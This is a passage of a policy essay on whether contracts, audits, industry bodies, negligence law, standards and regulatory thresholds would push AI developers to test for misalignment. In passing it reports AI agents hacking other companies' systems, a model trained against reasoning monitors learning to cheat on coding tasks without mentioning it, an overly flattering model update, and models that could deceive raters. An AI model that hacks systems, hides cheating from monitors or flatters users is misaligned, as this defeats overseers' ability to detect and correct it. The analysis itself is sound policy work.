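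Other public buyers have similar priorities. Since 2024, California has required bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they sell and to fill in a factsheet about it. In March 2025, a network of European public buyers, supported by the European Commission, published model contract clauses based on the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The clauses are optional for public bodies and cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Human oversight has some bearing on misalignment, but the clauses apply to a particular system, such as one that sorts job applications, and don't require anyone to test whether the underlying model would deceive its overseers.

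These conditions cover bias, accuracy, data and security, plus a general notion of safety that the buyer can interpret as it likes. None of them requires a developer to test for misalignment.

Buyers could set stricter safety conditions at low cost. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the companies that sell them frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want procurement rules to require explicit insurance against AI-related risks. For a developer with a 15% margin, the profit on a $4 million contract would cover the $600,000 cost of a first-level audit.

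### What companies accept

Large companies often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls over matters such as security and privacy, or a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. ISO 42001 is a newer standard for AI. To certify a company, an outside assessor checks that it has a working process for identifying and managing AI risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate.

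A certificate like this covers the company's process, not the model's behaviour. The company largely decides which risks matter, so a developer that dismisses misalignment in one line of its risk register could probably still pass.

AIUC, the insurance company where Trout works, has a standard for AI agents that comes closer. Outside testers check, among other things, whether an agent misuses its tools. A company that buys agents has good reason to care about this, since it would suffer if one deleted its files. But the certificate goes to the agent's seller, which often builds on another company's model. The seller can add filters and restrict permissions, but it can't do much about how the frontier developer trained the model.

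Private buyers could also write their own conditions. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends copying the structure of GSA's clause, which gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the new model, and a chance to test it. Zava doesn't assume that a private buyer has GSA's bargaining power. Most buyers would probably use the test to check whether the new model still does their work.

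### Taking a contractor's word

The US defence department has the longest experience of using contracts to change how suppliers run themselves. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information have had to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard. At first the department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied.

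Many contractors weren't complying. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined a sample and found that they did not consistently use required controls such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and report the result. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87% had scores below 70. (CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with compliance.)

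Lying about a score can be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf gets a share. According to the Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. It didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it settled for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

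Suppose the developer in the running example signs the $200 million contract and falsely says it has installed the safeguards. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the developer could owe $600 million. It would then expect to lose money by lying to save $20 million if it thought its chance of having to pay was above about 3%. But real settlements over cybersecurity have been far smaller. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022, and Raytheon and Nightwing paid $8.4 million in 2025. If the developer stood to lose only a settlement of that size, lying would save it money even if it were certain to get caught. It might also lose future contracts, which would probably worry it more.

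The Act covers only false statements that matter to the government's decision to pay. Vought tells agencies to mark the relevant AI requirements as material to payment, mainly so that they can terminate the contract of a seller that refuses to fix a violation. That label should also help prosecutors if a seller lies about meeting the requirements. If an agency ever required a misalignment test, marking it as material would help in the same way.

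Because self-assessment had worked badly, the department announced in 2019 that it would bring in outside assessors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. After years of redesign, the phase that relied on them was due to begin on November 10, 2026, but the department suspended it that July. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the rule would drive many companies out of defence work, and that estimated costs for small businesses exceeded $7 billion. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions a shortage of assessors.

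In a memorandum titled *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Pentagon told its purchasing officials to remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts as well as new ones. Contractors must still meet the underlying standard, and officials may still ask them to assess themselves.

The department then asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause, as might be expected from contractors affected by the programme. The department said it would rely on self-assessments and government-led evaluations in the meantime. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, opposed any loosening, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) that this is the wrong time for it. Federal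 News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force reviewing the programme had outlined some short- and medium-term changes by late October.

Certifying AI developers would be easier in some ways than certifying defence contractors. There are about five developers at the frontier, compared with tens of thousands of contractors, and all five could afford an assessment that might ruin a small machine shop. But AI auditors are scarce too. The department backed down partly because it feared losing suppliers, and a government with only five to choose from may fear this more.

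### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A buyer can also pressure a supplier to weaken its precautions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

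Anthropic was trying to limit how a customer used its model, which is different from testing the model for misalignment, but the two overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and an unreliable weapon could be one that does something its makers never intended.

Defence purchasing rules define a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier under these rules, the Pentagon must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The definition better fits a foreign company that hides a back door in its equipment than an American company that says openly what it won't allow.

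The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

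The government has a reasonable case. An army can't easily rely on software that its maker might alter or withdraw during an operation, and elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide which lawful uses are acceptable. But a developer can't correct misaligned behaviour that turns up after a sale unless it keeps some influence over the model. If that influence counts against a supplier, developers that want defence contracts have a reason to give it up.

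The government considered a similar principle for civilian contracts. In March, GSA sought comment on the first draft of its AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June version pulled back from an earlier proposal to let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

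A purchase condition replaces the developer's view of the risk with the buyer's, and the buyer may be less cautious. Anthropic cared enough about its restrictions to risk the contract. A developer that saw no point in them would have had no reason to refuse, so a buyer that wants fewer precautions will find it easiest to deal with developers that dismiss the risk.

### Losses that buyers don't bear

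Even a cautious buyer mainly wants protection from its own losses. Suppose the developer in the running example adds the $20 million cost of the safeguards to one customer's price. The experts estimate that the safeguards prevent $80 million of expected harm, so they are worth the money to that customer only if it would bear at least a quarter of the harm, which hardly any company would. Governments have more reason to demand precautions against harm to third parties, because they answer to many of the people who would suffer it.

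Consumers have no comparable bargaining power. Someone paying $20 a month for a chatbot can cancel, but can't negotiate a testing programme or check whether the developer did it. A phone maker that builds the chatbot into its products could do both, although it would probably worry most about embarrassing answers and leaked messages.

Models that a developer uses only internally are never sold, so conditions on the product don't affect them. A buyer could impose conditions on the company instead. The defence department's cybersecurity rules, for example, apply to a contractor's own computer networks rather than to the aircraft parts it sells. A large customer could insist that a developer test every model its staff use. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use too. But a developer that objected could give up the customer, which would be easier if its internal models earned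 it more than the contract.

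## Industry standards and customary practice

A developer that dismisses misalignment risk may still take a precaution because the rest of its industry does. Its competitors may insist on the precaution because an accident at one company would hurt them all. Its lawyers may warn that a court will compare its practices with those of its competitors. Or the precaution may be so cheap and useful that the developer would want it anyway.

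### Nuclear operators as each other's inspectors

The American nuclear power industry is a well-known example of an industry policing itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, voters and regulators were unlikely to blame only the company whose reactor had failed. By the end of the year, the operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, and every company with a reactor joined.

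*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected plants. Every year or two, a team that included engineers on loan from other operators visited each plant, watched people work and graded the plant. INPO kept the grades from the public but showed them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers whose business he was endangering.

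In 1980 the operators also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which required its members to belong to INPO. An operator that thought its plant was perfectly safe still had to let the inspectors in or lose its insurance.

INPO could not fine anyone or shut a reactor. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote to the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the company's top two executives soon left. INPO's criticism carried more weight once the NRC showed it would keep a reactor closed.

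The regulator's threat also gave operators a reason to discipline each other. In 1985 the NRC put off writing its own training rules because the industry had agreed to let INPO accredit its training programmes. An operator that dragged its feet risked bringing federal rules down on everybody. (A federal appeals court decided in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules all the same.)

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through nearly the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid.

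Whether AI developers would police each other depends on how much they think they have to lose. Suppose a catastrophe at the developer in the running example would cost each of four competitors $5 billion in lost customers and new restrictions. By the experts' estimates, the developer's safeguards would save each competitor an expected $40 million, or $160 million in total, so the competitors could justify spending a lot to pressure the developer. If they shared the developer's view that the risk is a hundred times lower, the safeguards would be worth only $0.4 million to each of them, and they probably wouldn't pressure it.

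AI's nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes advice on testing and safeguards, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps a company that wants to know about dangers. But the Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members, and a member that left would lose little.

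Giving an AI industry body powers like those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would be harder than it was in the nuclear industry. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and competitors who jointly shut out a rival can break antitrust law. The developers do share a reputation, however. Trout lists the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to that reputation as a collective action problem, meaning each company would like the others to pay for preventing it.

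### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but neither the *Montrose* nor the *T.J. Hooper* had a working receiver. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, although many captains brought their own.

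In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable care, but that a whole trade may lag behind in adopting new devices. Some precautions are so important that "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable radio was cheap, and the tugs' masters would have stayed in harbour if they had heard the forecast.

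Custom can therefore count against a developer without protecting it. If its competitors all run a certain test and it doesn't, a jury will probably want to know why, and "we thought the danger was imaginary" is a poor answer. If nobody runs the test, an injured person can still argue that everybody should have. In a 1947 case Hand put the comparison as a formula, under which someone is careless if

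B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Safeguards that cost $20 million and prevent an expected $80 million of harm pass easily, so a court that accepted the experts' figures could call the developer careless even if no competitor had bought them.

Among AI precautions, checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet looks most like the radio in *The T.J. Hooper*. It is cheap, the technology is old and nobody doubts that it helps. Searching a model for deceptive behaviour looks less similar, because experts disagree about what a good search involves, and a court would struggle to say which method the developer should have used.

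Industry custom, like the rest of negligence law, matters in court only after someone is hurt, so it means little to a developer that expects no harm. Its use in court also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their best practices, since publicizing a demanding test helps set the standard by which they could later be judged.

### Precautions that improve the product

Training from human feedback spread through the industry without inspectors or lawsuits to enforce it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, published the method in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In one demonstration, a person compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

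To train a language model with human feedback, developers have people compare its written answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Feedback training for a model the size of GPT-3 took less than 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3 itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used the same approach, in November 2022.

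Meta used the method for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, when Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist. A company could want a chatbot that did what people asked without fearing misalignment. In 2025, Trout described the method and its descendants as still central to frontier systems.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is popular, but the industry didn't necessarily adopt everything the method's inventors cared about. Raters reward answers they like, which aren't always honest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become overly flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A model that successfully deceived its raters would also score well.

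Current precautions differ a good deal in what they offer a developer that sees no risk of misalignment:

| Precaution | Benefit to a developer that sees no misalignment risk | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training from human feedback | A product that people want to use | Raters and a little computing power |
| Filters against dangerous requests | Less misuse and bad publicity | Computing power and some wrongly refused customers |
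| Properly isolated test environments | No accidental break-ins to explain | Engineers' time |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Finds bugs and cheating on tasks | Small, unless keeping the reasoning readable makes the model worse |
| Searching old records for incidents | Very little | Staff time, and awkward findings |
| Delaying a release to test for deception | None | Lost sales |

Research can make some of these precautions more attractive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes filters that block requests for help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. An early version added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, and a newer version that Anthropic described in January 2026 added about 1%. A developer that thinks the danger is small might reject the filter at 24% and accept it at 1%. People who worry about misalignment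 can therefore influence those who don't by making precautions less burdensome, without having to persuade them of the risk.

Monitoring a model's reasoning took little extra effort at first, because developers already had models reason in writing to solve harder problems. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and caught it cheating on programming tasks. When they also trained the model not to write about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. They recommended avoiding that kind of training, even if the resulting model was somewhat worse. A developer that doesn't expect its models to misbehave has little reason to follow this recommendation.

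Among safety practices, tests for rare catastrophes come closest to being an expense with no commercial return. Trout argues that companies neglect them, citing reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research given more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question's examples included biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The survey is weaker evidence than the rushed tests because it records researchers' opinions rather than what companies spend.

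### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four things:

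- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
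- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", had no penalties or timetable. Its text said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but Trump promised the same day that the government would not limit AI's development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

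The idea came from Zuckerberg rather than the government. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped win over the other guests. The industry had a shared reason to act because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

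On December 3 the companies agreed dates with the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
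| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The date for the board committee is especially soft, since companies only "will aim to" have it meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

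The accord tests whether companies whose leaders disagree about the risk will adopt the same practice. Trout notes that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and that in 2014 Musk compared AI to summoning a demon. Huang, by contrast, complained in January 2026 that talk of doom was unhelpful to society. Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios irresponsible in 2017, though in 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

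Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already put several of the practices in place, so their signatures don't establish that the accord will change what they do. Anthropic, for example, had already engaged METR to investigate its break-ins, so hiring an auditor by December 31 will not be a new practice for it. It would be stronger evidence of change if Nvidia or SpaceX began paying for tests that it had not run before September.

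Seeing the minimum standards due in January would also help. If all six companies published theirs and required tests for deception and loss of control, outsiders could compare the standards and the access each auditor gets. A company that gives its auditor months with its training logs has not adopted the same practice as one that allows two weeks of ordinary queries. The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a release because of something an auditor found, even though its leaders doubt the risk.

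Reports differ on what the auditors have to examine. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) describes their task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which would be close to a test for misalignment. Mascellino and Rugaber et al. describe a narrower task, assessing whether the company's controls work. A company with few controls could easily pass the narrower audit.

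The companies are most likely to agree on keeping models out of other people's computers, since even someone who shares LeCun's view of the 2026 incidents could support better sandboxes. According to the White House's December statement, the purpose of monitoring alignment is to stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. Better isolation at all six companies would be a real gain, but they could adopt it without testing how a model behaves when the isolation fails.

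### Formal standards

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Official bodies have been writing AI standards for years, though mostly about how companies manage risk rather than how their models behave.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its main standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, in December 2023. In 2025, it published a companion standard for the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001. ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, and by then developers will have replaced the models the committee had in mind.

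In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Once the Commission has approved such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the rules it covers. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. Delays in writing standards can therefore delay a legal duty even when no one has voted against it. Frontier developers can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard for their models exists.

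In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and began work on standards for AI agents the following month. Shared test methods would make developers' results easier to compare, but would neither require developers to run the tests nor specify which results should stop a release.

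### What the least willing member will accept

Critics of industry agreements expect them to require only what the least willing member will accept. Suppose five developers value the $20 million safeguards at $80 million, $60 million, $40 million, $10 million and $0.8 million. If all five must agree, they will reject the safeguards and adopt a standard that costs at most $0.8 million. The accord fits this pattern. Six companies agreed to have controls without agreeing on what the controls must achieve, and two other companies at the lunch would not sign.

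Voting helps somewhat, because the safeguards would win a majority of three to two. They would still fail under ISO's rule, which requires approval from two-thirds of the participating national bodies. The two outvoted developers could also leave. The more reluctant one estimates that leaving would save it $19.2 million, so it would stay only if membership were worth at least that much to it.

Members that left INPO would have lost their insurance and attracted the NRC's attention. INPO also graded plants against the best in the industry instead of a minimum that everyone could meet, so a mediocre operator received a mediocre grade even if it had broken no rule. AI companies could copy the grading without a new law by letting the Frontier Model Forum or an outside body rank their safety practices and show the rankings to their boards. The penalty for leaving would be harder to copy because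 no insurer or regulator currently requires them to belong to such a body.

A weak agreement can still be useful if it later becomes binding. The voluntary safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul in 2024 became a legal duty in California within two years. Zuckerberg likewise told reporters that the accord "is a start". But California still lets each company choose its own thresholds, and a law based on the accord could also let each company write its own "minimum internal standards".

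A weak agreement can also take the place of a stronger law. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued in response to the accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The nuclear industry's experience partly supports his argument, since its self-policing worked alongside a regulator that could close reactors. Trump has promised AI companies that he won't restrict them, so for now the threat of regulation comes mainly from Congress and the states.

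## Developers the rules do not reach

Even if every law, audit, insurance policy and purchasing condition worked as intended, a developer could avoid them by staying below the size at which they apply, building in a country without such rules, modifying a model that somebody else has published, or keeping its own model private. A developer that dismisses misalignment risk has more reason to do this, because it sees compliance as a burden with no benefit.

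### Below the threshold

Lawmakers usually decide which models to regulate by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in operations such as single multiplications. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26, and California requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model using ten times California's threshold without having to publish a framework, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

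Computing thresholds also go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

The cost of running a model of a given ability is falling faster still. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates the fall at about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question. Estimates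 vary a lot with the test and the method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

Running costs are a poor guide to training thresholds, partly because they fall when chips get cheaper, which doesn't change how many operations a model needs. The eight-month figure is more relevant but rests on older data. If a capability needs k times the threshold today, and the requirement halves every h months, it drops below the threshold after h × log₂(k) months:

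| Computing power the capability needs today | Time until it drops below the threshold, halving every 8 months | The same, if training needs fell 13-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times the threshold | 8 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 19 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 11 months |
| 100 times | 53 months | 22 months |

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, another developer could match Grok 4 while staying below California's compute threshold by about February 2027, some thirteen months after the law took effect.

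Meanwhile, cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more models over the threshold of 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. The forecast counts models rather than developers, but if each developer had five such models, 9 to 30 developers would be over the threshold, compared with about five at the frontier now. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more models over time while missing some with the capabilities that worried lawmakers.

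The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on the model's capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies according to measures such as their total spending on AI research, which would cover the start-up with rich investors but not a small company that cheaply reproduces last year's frontier models.

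There is a decent argument for exempting that company, because compliance costs weigh more on small firms and larger developers will usually have reached the same ability first, giving regulators time to learn whether it is dangerous. But they won't have had long, since the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A state testing body could use that year to develop a short screening test from what it learned from the large developers. It could then give the test to every developer above a much lower threshold and impose the full duties only on those whose models had worrying results.

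### One optimist is enough

Even if every developer is careful, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous system grows with the number of developers. If ten developers could each release the same kind of dangerous system, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With five developers the chance is about 23%, and with thirty it is about 79%.

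Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member with the most favourable estimate of its value decides whether it happens, even if no one is reckless or biased. The unilateralist's curse can occur without a race, unlike the winner's curse, which helps explain why an overconfident developer may lead one.

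Developers' judgments aren't fully independent, since they read the same research and use similar tests. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5% however many developers there were. The real chance is probably between 5% and the figure for fully independent judgments. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should share their evidence, take a vote, or hold back when they find that most of the others would. A dismissive developer is unlikely to volunteer for any of this, because it thinks the others are mistaken.

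A regulator with a veto helps a great deal if it covers every developer. Suppose the regulator and ten developers each wrongly approve a dangerous system 5% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that the system is released is then about 2%, because the regulator and at least one developer must both be wrong. If two of the developers are outside the regulator's reach, the chance rises to about 11%, nearly all of it because of those two. If one of the two dismisses the risk and would misjudge a dangerous system half the time, the chance is about 53%.

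The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes, since a single regulator's mistake can block a safe system. If ten governments each had a veto and a 5% chance of independently rejecting a safe system, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one blocked it. So it makes more sense to bring the developers the rules don't reach under one competent regulator than to add more regulators for those already covered.

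### Building in another country

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. Doing so to avoid a test would be expensive for a company that wants European customers, but a company that sells mainly in its home market outside the EU would lose little.

China, where most of the leading developers outside the United States are based, has binding rules aimed mainly at dangers other than misalignment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that since August 2023 companies have had to register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, they must show, among other things, that a model upholds core socialist values and doesn't discriminate. In form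 this is stricter than Californian or EU law. A company has to comply whatever it believes about misalignment, but it can pass without checking whether the model deceives its overseers.

China's national AI safety framework lists loss of human control as a risk, but it isn't binding. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including through "alignment checks". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require both safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks. Companies must already submit their public models to a regulator before release, so the regulator could add these tests without creating a new approval process.

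### The British argument against testing at home

Britain has a respected AI Security Institute but no law that requires developers to work with it. On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to independent testers before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making such tests compulsory.

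Reynolds argued that no single country could legislate for the most advanced models, because they come first from the United States and then, after a lag, from China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He said a British law would be "counterproductive" if it led to the country losing access to these models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds his view that Britain might then lack the technology it needs to deal with the risks. The government would rather seek common rules through its 2027 G20 presidency, including a proposed Manchester Compact on AI safety.

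Reynolds is right that Britain can't slow American or Chinese development by itself. But a law requiring a test has the more modest purpose of finding out what a model does before British hospitals and banks rely on it. The question is whether developers would withhold their models rather than submit to the test.

The record so far gives some reason to doubt it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in Britain. Regulation seemed to be the main cause in most cases, but this usually meant data protection law, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. This evidence is limited because the Commission could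 not yet fine developers under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and because a compulsory test before release would be more demanding than most of what the EU requires.

If a developer had $40 billion in annual revenue and made 3% of it in Britain, its British sales would be $1.2 billion and, at a 15% margin, its British profit would be $180 million. It would be very unlikely to give that up to avoid a $2 million test. It might well release the model elsewhere first, though, since a month's delay in Britain would cost it only about $15 million in profit. Reynolds's worry is therefore more plausible if it is about late access rather than no access. Late access could matter if attackers were using the new model while British defenders waited for it. The government could reduce that risk by setting a short deadline for the test or by letting defenders use the model during the test.

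The present voluntary arrangement can also fail. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models before reversing the decision in October. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and of a power to stop a release. But a legal right wouldn't help much against a White House ban. If the White House forbade a company to let British officials test its model, and Britain forbade the company to sell the model in Britain without that testing, Britain would lose the model, as Reynolds fears.

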